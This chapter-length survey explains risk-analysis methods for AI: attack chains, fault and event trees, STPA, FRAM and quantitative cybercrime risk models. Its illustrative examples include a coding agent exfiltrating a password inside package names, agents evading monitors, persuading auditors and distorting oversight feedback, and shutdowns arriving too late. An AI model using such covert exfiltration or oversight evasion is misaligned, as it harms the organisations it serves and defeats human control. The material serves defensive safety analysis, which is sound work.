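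The analyst then has to match the tree to particular attackers. A bored graduate student will usually not resort to bribery or blackmail, so the analyst can remove those branches. AI makes branches harder to rule out, because a person with an AI model may be able to carry out attacks that used to require a specialist. If the attacker is the AI agent itself, the analyst also can't remove branches on the assumption that it fears prison. The coding agent's resources are probably better measured by the number of commands it can execute before the run ends than in dollars.

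### Attack chains and their bottlenecks

An *attack chain* lists the stages of a typical attack in order. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. A defender can interrupt the attack at any stage.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use the chain to decide which AI capabilities are worth testing. Their team at Google DeepMind argues that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled. The framework has four steps:

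1. Collect representative attack chains. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types, including phishing, malware and denial of service.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most.
3. Design tests of whether an AI model can make those stages cheaper.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for the change in cost.

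To identify bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, with a colleague of median skill and no AI tools. The team converted working days into dollars and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine cases and took 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven cases and averaged 19%. Installation averaged only 3%.

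These shares limit how much AI can save at each stage. A model that did all the installation work for free would cut the cost of an average attack by only 3%, whatever its test scores. One that did the same for weaponisation would cut it by 36%, and reconnaissance would then make up 19/64, or about 30%, of the remaining cost. Bottlenecks therefore shift as AI improves, so the analysis needs to be repeated.

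The estimates are fairly rough. In six of the 13 cases, one expert made the initial estimate and a second commented on it. Among the cases where the final stage was a bottleneck, one outlier, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raises that stage's average cost from $16,500 to $525,000. The 10% rule also measures expense, which is not quite the same as difficulty, since a cheap step can still stop an attacker who lacks a particular skill or login.

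The team tested the framework once, on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model. The model solved 11 of 50 hacking exercises, with success rates of 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are now out of date, but their pattern suggested that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion, where the model did better. Rodriguez and colleagues published solve rates and a heat map of potential cost reductions. They did not compare how long attackers took with and without the model, so the step from test results to attack costs, which is the point of the framework, remains largely untested.

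### Pathways for six catastrophic risks

Cyberattacks have a long enough history that analysts can draw typical chains from past cases, but for most catastrophic AI risks they have to construct the chain by reasoning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six such risks, describing each chain first in three terms and then as a flowchart of an example scenario.

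| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Model with relevant capabilities | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains, international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
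| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Destabilised international environment | Could be almost anything | Conflict and war |

The flowcharts are most useful for showing where to intervene. For the biological risk, measures can help at both ends of the causal chain, from limiting what a biological design tool can do to reducing the severity of a pandemic. For sudden loss of control, Chin places the measures mainly before the hazard exists, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want, so most of the measures have to come later, in how society adopts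 AI and supports people who lose their work.

Nobody has tested these pathways or assigned them probabilities or severities. Each flowchart shows one scenario, and the one for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction. Chin pairs every risk with a historical analogy, such as the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States or the 1973 coup in Chile. The analogies make the outcomes easier to imagine, but people alone carried out the coup, so it is little evidence of how likely an AI system is to succeed at one. The pathways are best used as first drafts for someone else to break into smaller steps.

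### Where these methods break down

The "event" column fits the last three rows poorly. Chin says that environmental harm from AI builds up continuously, with no single event that triggers it. The displacement of human labour would also take years. An event tree has to start from a specific event, and a gradual harm doesn't have one. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Chin uses as an analogy for gradual loss of control, erased almost $1 trillion from US share prices in less than half an hour. An event tree could start with the large sell order that helped set off the crash, but it would then leave out the years in which trading firms handed decisions to algorithms, when most of the useful interventions were possible. An analyst can partly get round this by turning a trend into an event, such as "software makes half of all lending decisions without human review", but then has to make up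 the threshold.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose the company installs two alarms, each of which misses 10% of attempts. If they are independent, both miss the same attempt 1% of the time. But if both read the same log, and the log is down 5% of the time, both miss at least 5% of attempts. The analyst can fix this by drawing the log outage as a basic event under both alarms, so that it appears in the cut sets. This works only for shared causes that somebody has noticed. With AI, an obvious one to look for is a shared model, since a monitor built on the same model as the agent may well be compromised by the same planted instructions.

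Shared causes can also lower the 86% figure while making the worst batches more harmful. Suppose the 20% miss rate comes from safeguards that fail completely in one batch of 1,000 runs out of five and catch everything in the other four. Harm still occurs in 0.2% of runs on average. The chance of at least one theft in a batch falls to about 20%, but a bad batch now brings about ten thefts. A company that could survive one theft but not ten would be worse off, even though the chance of any theft in a batch is much lower.

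Adaptive actors break the same assumption by learning. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker uses 100 failed attempts to design the next one, so a model that treats the attempts as independent and alike will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Persistence substantially raises the risk even without learning. If the coding agent makes three separate tries in a run, each with a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. Harm then occurs in about 0.5% of runs, and the chance of a theft in 1,000 runs rises from 86% to 99%. An agent that learned from each block would succeed even more often. The analyst therefore needs to know whether a blocked attempt ends the run or the agent tries another way.

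The hardest harms to trace are those in which no part fails. When the agent sends the password out inside a package name, its tools all work as designed, so FMEA has no failure mode to list and a fault tree has no broken component to put at the bottom. Somebody who has already thought of the trick can add it as a basic event, but building the tree would not have helped them find it. Koessler and Schuett doubt for related reasons that fault and event trees on their own can give deep insight into catastrophic AI risks, since these trees reduce technical, economic and political interactions to linear chains of yes-or-no events. For the coding agent, the missing questions are about control, namely who decides what counts as a legitimate package request and what that person would have to see to refuse one.

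## Analysing control loops and everyday practice

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for hazards in how controllers direct a system and receive feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue for STPA using accidents in which no part broke. In one, the Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as its legs touched the ground. The leg sensors gave false signals while the legs were unfolding. This noise was normal, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software treated it as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

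The coding agent's trick of hiding the password in a package name follows the same pattern. Leveson and Thomas also argue that fault trees and event trees require failures random enough to have a probability, and that software and people don't fail that way. This is slightly overstated, since a company can run its agent a thousand times and count how often it tries to escape. But the count doesn't help with a design mistake that none of those runs triggers.

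### The four steps of STPA

The analyst starts with losses, the outcomes that the system's owners refuse to accept. For the coding agent, the loss is that customer records leave the company's control. The analyst then draws a boundary around what the company can control. The agent, the relay, the staff and the cloud account settings are inside it, while the package sites and any criminals are outside.

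In STPA, a *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss if conditions outside the boundary are bad enough, which is narrower than a source of possible harm. Here it might be "the agent can send data to the public internet while it can read a working password". Negating the hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must never be able to do both at once. Analysts usually add a fallback, for example that if the agent can do both, the company must notice and cancel the password.

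In step 2, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom. Arrows pointing down are *control actions*, such as an engineer's order to stop a run, and arrows pointing up are feedback. An AI agent fits more easily here than in a data-flow diagram, which shows where data goes, because one component can be both controller and controlled. The agent takes orders from the engineer and gives orders to the test machines.

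Each controller also has a *process model*, its understanding of whatever it controls. In the staff's process model, the relay carries only packages. This is wrong, and the diagram shows why nobody has corrected it. The staff receive the command log from the agent, but they get no feedback from the relay.

Step 3 is a search for *unsafe control actions*. The analyst takes every control action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the staff's power to cut off the relay, the result might be:

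| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The staff do not take it | The agent is sending data out, but the alert looks like an ordinary download and the staff leave the relay on. |
| The staff take it, and this creates a hazard | The alarm sends its messages through the relay. Cutting the relay silences the alarm while the agent still has an engineer's temporary connection. |
| The timing is wrong | Too late: the password has already left in a package name. Too early: the staff have not yet recorded where the agent was sending data, so they do not know that the password is gone. |
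| The duration is wrong | Too short: an engineer turns the relay back on to meet a deadline, with the fault still there. Too long: other teams run short of packages and set up connections that nobody monitors. |

A fault tree for the theft would probably include the first row but might well omit the second and last rows, where the safeguard itself causes the problem.

Step 4 explains how each unsafe action could come about. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, presents a formal way to do this, which Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set out as four questions. Suppose the relay goes off too late. The four questions might lead to these *loss scenarios*:

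1. *The feedback is right, but the controller acts wrongly.* The staff see the alert at once, but company rules require a director's approval and the director is on a flight.
2. *The feedback is wrong, missing or late.* The alert waits in a queue for an hour.
3. *The order is right, but it does not get through.* The shutdown command goes to an old relay that is no longer in use.
4. *The order gets through, but the system does not respond as expected.* The relay goes off, but the agent carries on over the temporary connection.

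Each scenario needs a different repair. A faster alarm fixes the second and does nothing for the other three.

### Assuming the worst outside the system

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard in terms of "worst-case environmental conditions", and the analyst does not estimate how likely those conditions are. An accident in their handbook shows why this can be wise. A car rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On a ferry, the boat's motion triggered the device, and the disabled cars brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst who had estimated the chance of a false alarm from cars in car parks would have judged the risk to be low.

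Slides from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, apply the same definition to security vulnerabilities and count intentional losses, so an analyst can use STPA for attacks as well as accidents. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines risk by how well the controls can keep a system within its safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. Her definition keeps the scenario from Kaplan and Garrick's triplets but drops the probability, p.

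The main benefit of STPA is that a team cannot dismiss a hazard by assuming that the outside world is friendly. The company has to remove the password or close the route out, even though a manager might argue that no criminal is watching for one company's leaked password. The analysis also stays valid for longer. The relay's DREAD score went out of date when the company installed a stronger agent, but the hazard of an agent with both a route out and a password existed before and after that change.

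The worst-case rule also changes how the analyst treats "no internet access". The sandbox is inside the boundary, so its isolation is a constraint the company has to enforce, and in step 4 the analyst looks for ways enforcement could fail. Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change, planned or unplanned, in the assumptions behind a design. She proposes writing those assumptions down during the hazard analysis and using them as warning signs. One assumption for the sandbox would be that the relay forwards only package requests, which an engineer could test every week.

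The worst-case rule hides how much outside conditions affect risk. Suppose one hazard leads to a theft only if criminals have already taken over a particular package site, while another leads to a theft whenever somebody scans the internet for open machines, which happens every day. The method lists both as hazards without ranking the second above the first. The rule also ignores protection from outside the system boundary. If the cloud provider chooses to block most suspicious logins, the company's risk is lower, but an analyst following the rule has to assume that the provider blocks none.

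Much of the analysis therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. If the company stops using public package sites and keeps its own checked copies, the package source moves inside the boundary, and the analyst examines how it could go wrong instead of assuming that it has.

### Causes that an unstructured review may miss

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried STPA on an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and may or may not be trustworthy. The threat was that the agent would leak the company's secret code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same set-up, so Mylius could compare the results with theirs.

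Several of the causes Mylius found have little to do with software. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to send code out but lets the agent continue under closer watch, because managers want the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist on a shutdown. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to pass work that the auditor would otherwise find highly suspicious. This requires both a channel for the agent's arguments to reach the auditor and an auditor open to persuasion. Reviewers who examined the software and the staff separately could each find one of these conditions and consider it harmless.

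Mylius also describes a purely technical cause. A program issues a command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of it in place, and the program receives no feedback that the wipe failed. This is the same kind of gap as the missing arrow from the relay.

These results are good evidence that STPA can find organisational causes, but weaker evidence that other approaches miss them. Mylius points out that the safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and that other systematic methods might have led to similar findings. Nobody reviewed the same set-up without a structured method for comparison, and the company was imaginary.

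Companies may also object that STPA is slow and needs a lot of staff. Mylius responds by citing a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. That is little staff time for a company of Google's size, and the engineers found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But the estimate of four incidents was made in hindsight, and engineers know these services far better than anyone knows the inside of an AI model.

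Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, produced something more reusable, a set of prompts for analysts of any system that includes AI. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They took the simplest arrangement, in which people oversee a system with an AI inside it, and went round the control loop part by part. Their causes include these:

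| Part of the loop | Example of a cause |
|---|---|
| The controller's rules for acting | People know that they should take the AI offline but depend on it too much to do so. |
| The controller's process model | Tests underestimated the AI's abilities, so the safeguards suit a weaker system. |
| The system under control | The AI has goals of its own and follows orders only when they do not interfere. |
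| The channels for orders and feedback | The AI manipulates the check on who is giving orders, so that a genuine order appears to come from an impostor. |

The list shows how an AI differs from the machinery that engineers usually put at the bottom of a control loop. Unlike a valve, which can stick but doesn't tamper with its pressure gauge, an AI system that understands its situation could distort the feedback and therefore the controller's process model. Analysts therefore can't safely examine the parts of the loop one at a time, and Barrett and colleagues stress that most of their scenarios involve several parts.

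Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. In one scenario, staff add a search term, the AI's whole pattern of flagging changes unexpectedly, and it detects fewer threats than before. Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, but they had created both the framework and the example.

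The case also shows how broadly they use "loss of control". In STAMP, control has been lost whenever a system with controls leaves its safe limits, so a missed bomb threat counts even if the agency can switch the AI off at any time. An analyst who uses the prompts to study loss of control in the usual, much narrower sense will have to discard some results.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They considered only one arrangement and only the period when the system is in use. They left out groups of AI agents, AI systems that alter their own training, and people who deliberately subvert the controls. They also consider it an open question whether the approach works for AI far more capable than people.

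Some causes of accidents take years to develop. A company that has had no accidents may conclude that its safeguards were unnecessary and relax them, even if it was just lucky. Controls then weaken without any single decision that an analyst could mark as unsafe, and the four columns of an STPA table are poorly suited to recording this gradual change.

### A frontier developer reconstructed from public documents

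Carlucci and colleagues used STPA alongside two related methods, one for plans on paper and the other for everyday work. They studied a generic frontier developer whose staff use an AI coding agent, and modelled the company on regulations and documents published by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave it reasonable safeguards, including restricted environments for at least some agents, automated monitoring, human review of code and a process for reporting incidents. They counted control as lost when people could no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

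*Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) is for systems that analysts know only from a description. It normally starts from a "concept of operations", a document that sets out who is in charge of what. AI developers don't publish one, so the team wrote one from safety frameworks, model documentation and legislation. They then filled in a 21-row table. Each row listed a controller, a control action, the thing it acts on and the feedback. Where the documents lacked the information, the team recorded the gap instead of guessing. This produced about 50 findings on whether the published arrangements were complete and consistent.

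The public documents describe the controls closest to the agent in some detail but often do not name anyone responsible for them. For instance, they identify a senior safety officer who can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict a model once it is in use. They also do not name anyone to prepare the catastrophic risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires.

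The first of these gaps is less clear-cut than it sounds because, according to another row of the same table, the safety officer makes decisions that can restrict the scope of deployment. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that the company may have people in these roles without saying so, but they show that an outsider can't check whether it does.

The STPA models three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. It defines six losses, from stolen intellectual property to the loss of human control over the company's code, and eight hazards, such as an agent with more permissions than its task requires.

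The most useful STPA finding is that the oversight team can recognise a dangerous output, follow the proper procedure and stop the agent, and still be too late. In the public documents that give a figure, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds issues 180 in half an hour. The fault tree for the stolen records had a basic event in which the safeguards miss the attempt, whereas in this scenario they catch it after the records have been taken.

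The team generated about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into 35 types. In one type, an engineer withdraws a permission but the agent still holds a login issued before the change. An analyst who treated "the agent has no permission" as a fixed assumption would have missed this.

The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) is for situations where everyone does their job normally and the result is still dangerous. The analyst describes the work as a set of connected activities and looks at how ordinary variation in one affects the others. Carlucci and colleagues used six activities: developing software with the agent, generating the code, adding it to the company's systems, monitoring the agent, providing the computers and setting policy.

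Setting policy was the weak point because it shapes the first four activities at once. Over several months, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate. Staff delete alert rules that have never caught anything. The agent writes more code, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken control because they respond to the same pressure to get work done. Carlucci and colleagues call this *correlated control drift*.

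Suppose, for illustration, that four independent checks each miss 10% of problems. Then 0.1⁴ of problems, or 1 in 10,000, get past all four. If each check drifts until it misses 20%, the figure becomes 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000. A manager who looks at only one check would see its miss rate double, but the company would let through 16 times as many problems. The true increase could be larger, because checks that weaken under the same pressure are also more likely to miss the same problems.

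FRAM suits AI agents less well than STPA does. Its users normally assume that technology behaves predictably and that most variation comes from people. The team had to drop this assumption because an AI agent's output varies about as much as a person's. FRAM also rests on the assumption that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The team rejected two of its initial patterns, one because the company's safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. These rejections are mildly reassuring because they suggest the method doesn't simply confirm every suspicion.

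The findings fit together fairly well. STECA showed that the public documents do not identify who keeps the policies behind the controls up to date, and the drift in the FRAM analysis could result if nobody does. Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, but this order is untested because they ran all three in parallel.

### Judgement, data and probabilities

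All three methods depend on the analyst's judgement about which losses count, where the system ends and who is a controller. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards.

The STPAs by Carlucci and colleagues and by Mylius both concern an AI agent working inside an AI company, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much two such analyses can differ. Mylius's model has more than a dozen people, teams and programs and 18 hazards, while Carlucci and colleagues' has three controllers and eight hazards. Each analysis lists six losses, but only Mylius includes lost research productivity, and only Carlucci and colleagues include the loss of human control. Part of the difference comes from scope, because Mylius was mainly concerned with code theft.

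Both analyses nevertheless include a shutdown that comes too late. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the studies were independent, but Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius's paper and thank him for his comments. So far, no one seems to have asked two separate teams to analyse the same AI company.

Carlucci and colleagues reply that variation is normal for methods of this kind, which make judgements auditable without eliminating them. This defence is reasonable. A reader who thinks the cloud provider should be a controller can see that it is missing from the diagram, add it and work out which hazards change, which would be impossible if an expert had only said that the system was safe.

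An auditor can check only the judgements that are written down. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to generate the STPA scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. If both the models and the team missed a scenario, the analysis contains no judgement about it for an auditor to check.

Outside analysts also lack operational data. Carlucci and colleagues were surprised by how much they could analyse using public documents, but they could not confirm that any of the hazards or patterns they identified occurs in practice. This limits FRAM most, because its users should be observing how people work, not reading about how they are supposed to work. The few public figures include about 1,000 moderately serious alerts that OpenAI's monitoring sent for further investigation over five months, and about 30 case summaries that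 reviewers at Anthropic read each week. Totals like these cannot show whether reviewers are becoming more or less careful.

The team would like developers to report regularly how long it takes to act on an alert, how many exceptions to the permission rules exist and how old they are, and how much code the agent writes per reviewer. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so the team proposes publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. This seems sensible. Of the proposed remedies, regular reporting is the most likely to reveal drift, which a single inspection can easily miss.

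None of the methods yields probabilities. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data is scarce and the event has no precedent. Carlucci and colleagues add that loss of control has no agreed breakdown into steps and that tests of propensity are still immature. They chose not to rank their findings because estimates based on public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

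This restraint is probably right for an outsider. It is harder to accept inside a company, where a manager with 35 types of scenario and money for three repairs has to choose among them. Mylius suggests concentrating on the unsafe actions that lead to the worst losses. This helps, but ranking by severity alone does not distinguish likely disasters from remote ones.

The two kinds of analysis can often be combined. In the event tree for the coding agent, the staff stopped 60% of the attempts that got past the filter, so records were stolen in 200 of 100,000 runs. Suppose an STPA shows that alerts take 30 minutes to reach the staff, while a theft takes ten. The staff would then stop none of those attempts, and the number of harmful runs would rise to 500. The control-loop diagram gives the company a reason to doubt the 60% figure, but replacing it requires measuring or estimating how long alerts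 and thefts take.

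## Estimating likelihood and damage

A company can time its own alerts, but someone must estimate how many criminal groups will attack it next year and how much AI will help them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) set out a six-step method for making these estimates. They have tried it most thoroughly on AI-assisted cybercrime.

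### The annual-risk formula

The method multiplies four *risk factors*:

annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The result is an expected loss, which is the average loss across the many ways the year could go. The success probability comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step, as in the coding agent's theft.

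Suppose criminals steal customer records from small firms. They have to break in, find the records and copy them out. Without AI, these steps succeed 20%, 25% and 40% of the time, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.02. With AI, the first two rise to 30% each, which gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036. The other figures are also invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
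|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.02 | 0.036 | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Annual risk | $20 million | $78 million | 3.9 |

The annual risk nearly quadruples, although no single factor doubles. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which shows how much each factor contributes. On this scale, the higher success probability accounts for ln 1.8 / ln 3.9, or about 43%, of the increase, so an evaluator who looked only at that factor would miss more than half of it.

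The formula has a predecessor in cybersecurity, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which combines the frequency of threats, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss. Jackson and colleagues describe FAIR as the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. The SaferAI version splits frequency into actors and attempts, because AI might attract new criminals without leading existing ones to attack more often, or the reverse.

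The formula's terms have different meanings for loss of control. For the coding agent, the actors would be the agents at work and the attempts would be their runs. An analyst can estimate the total risk but not the uplift, because without AI there is no agent and so no AI-free baseline.

### The six steps

1. *Choose the scenarios.* The analyst combines types of actor, target and attack. In the cyber example this gives 560 combinations, and the analyst keeps a few that are plausible, have happened before and seem likely to benefit from AI.
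2. *Break each scenario into factors.* The analyst splits the chain of steps until an expert could reasonably estimate each one.
3. *Estimate the baseline.* The analyst uses crime statistics, case studies and expert review to put a value on every factor in a world without useful AI.
4. *Choose key risk indicators.* These are measurements of an AI system's behaviour, such as test scores, that give indirect evidence about a factor.
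5. *Estimate the uplift.* Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had AI at various levels of capability.
6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer simulation turns them into a range of annual losses.

Step 2 involves a trade-off in how narrowly to define each step of the chain. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But experts may picture different versions of a narrow step, and a detailed chain leaves out any route its designer did not think of. An expert who estimates the likelihood of a broad step such as "the attacker gets in" allows for those routes without listing them.

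For step 3, the SaferAI team ran a small check on its reviewers. It secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with their justifications, and the cybersecurity expert who reviewed the model objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, and the planted errors were probably easier to spot than an honest estimate that is wrong by half.

Step 4 uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring any AI model. The analyst ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five. In step 5, the experts answer this question for each task: if this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten), how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to complete this step?

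The experts' answers form a lookup table from test results to risk factors. When a new AI model comes out, the analyst can test it and read off the new values without consulting the experts again. This is the method's main practical advantage, but it depends on experts being able to use results from a benchmark of hacking tasks to estimate quite different things, such as how many people turn to crime.

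### Asking experts

*Structured elicitation* is a procedure for getting estimates from experts, designed to limit the influence of outspoken participants and first impressions. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts separately give estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds.

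The SaferAI team used a variant called IDEA, in which the experts also discuss their first estimates as a group before revising them. Each expert gives four numbers for every question: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. Asking for the extremes separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Delphi can handle large panels when the questions are broad. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable and who is most responsible for dealing with them. Detailed risk models require much more work from each expert. One cyber scenario with ten factors and five capability levels requires 50 sets of estimates per expert and up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the team skips any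 step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI, since its success rate has little room to rise.

Another option is to ask experts to estimate the whole risk at once. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models reach several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold rise is a clear result for a policymaker, but a critic who thinks it too high cannot tell whether the experts expect more attackers, more skilled attackers or deadlier pathogens.

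Experts also disagree about narrow questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) piloted the approach with two expert panels on a single step, malware development. Both panels started from the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without AI, but their average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on a typical task.

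### From estimates to a range of losses

Each expert's numbers have to become a curve that shows which values the expert considers likely. For probabilities, the SaferAI team uses the *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The height of the curve at p is proportional to

pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹,

where α and β determine the position of the peak and the width. Suppose an expert's best guess for breaking in is 25%, and the expert is 90% sure that the true figure lies between 10% and 55%. A Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 7 fits this closely. Its peak is at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) = 25%, but its mean is α/(α + β) = 30%, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

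Quantities such as the number of attempts have no natural ceiling, so the team uses a stretched version of the beta distribution called the PERT distribution. It runs from a minimum a to a maximum b, peaks at the best guess m, and has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. If the best guess is 30 attempts and the range is 10 to 110, the mean is 40, a third higher than the best guess.

*Monte Carlo simulation* then combines the curves. The computer draws a random value from each factor's curve, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this, usually thousands of times. The results show the range of possible annual losses, so a regulator can find the average loss or the share of results above, say, $100 million.

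In each draw, the computer takes all the values from one randomly chosen expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert expects 20 attempts per group with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 40 attempts with a 4% chance. They predict 0.2 and 1.6 successes per group, an average of 0.9. Averaging each factor first would give 30 × 2.5% = 0.75, which understates the risk.

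These curves show uncertainty about averages, not how much attacks vary. Experts also find it hard to account for very rare disasters when they estimate an average. If a typical attack costs $500,000 but one in 1,000 costs $1 billion, the true average is about $1.5 million, three times what an expert who thinks only of typical attacks would estimate. Murray and colleagues accept that the method probably understates such risks and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

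### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of the others involve stealing or selling login details, and one involves knocking websites offline. The remaining four cover ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The paper pairs small and large targets to see whether AI helps attackers move up to bigger ones. The models express all losses in dollars, so they include deaths from a sabotaged water plant only to the extent that someone assigns those deaths a dollar value.

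Two benchmarks supply the key risk indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. The team estimated risk at two levels of AI capability. The "state of the art" level, as of October 2025, means scores of 55% on Cybench, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by OpenAI's Codex. Elsewhere the team rounds the Cybench score to 60%. At the "saturated" level, AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

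The state-of-the-art level is now a year old, and newer models have almost certainly passed it. Claude models went from solving about 20% of Cybench tasks to 55% between February and October 2025, and at that pace they would have solved the rest by about August 2026. This straight-line projection is crude, but it suggests that the saturated level is now the better guide for factors that depend on Cybench. Models were much further from solving every task in BountyBench. Once models solve every task in a benchmark, the lookup table has no row for a stronger model, so the team has to find a harder benchmark and question the experts again.

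Human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Some of their answers were odd, with one expert giving a figure that was a third of the baseline and another giving the same figure for every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable.

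For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert reviewed the results. According to these models, state-of-the-art AI raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Which of the four factors contributes most to the increase varies by scenario, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker.

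The size of the uplift depends heavily on who estimates it. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The losses simulated from the human estimates are also very lopsided. More than three-quarters of them fall below the average, so a company that budgets for the average would usually have money left over. A few enormous losses raise the average.

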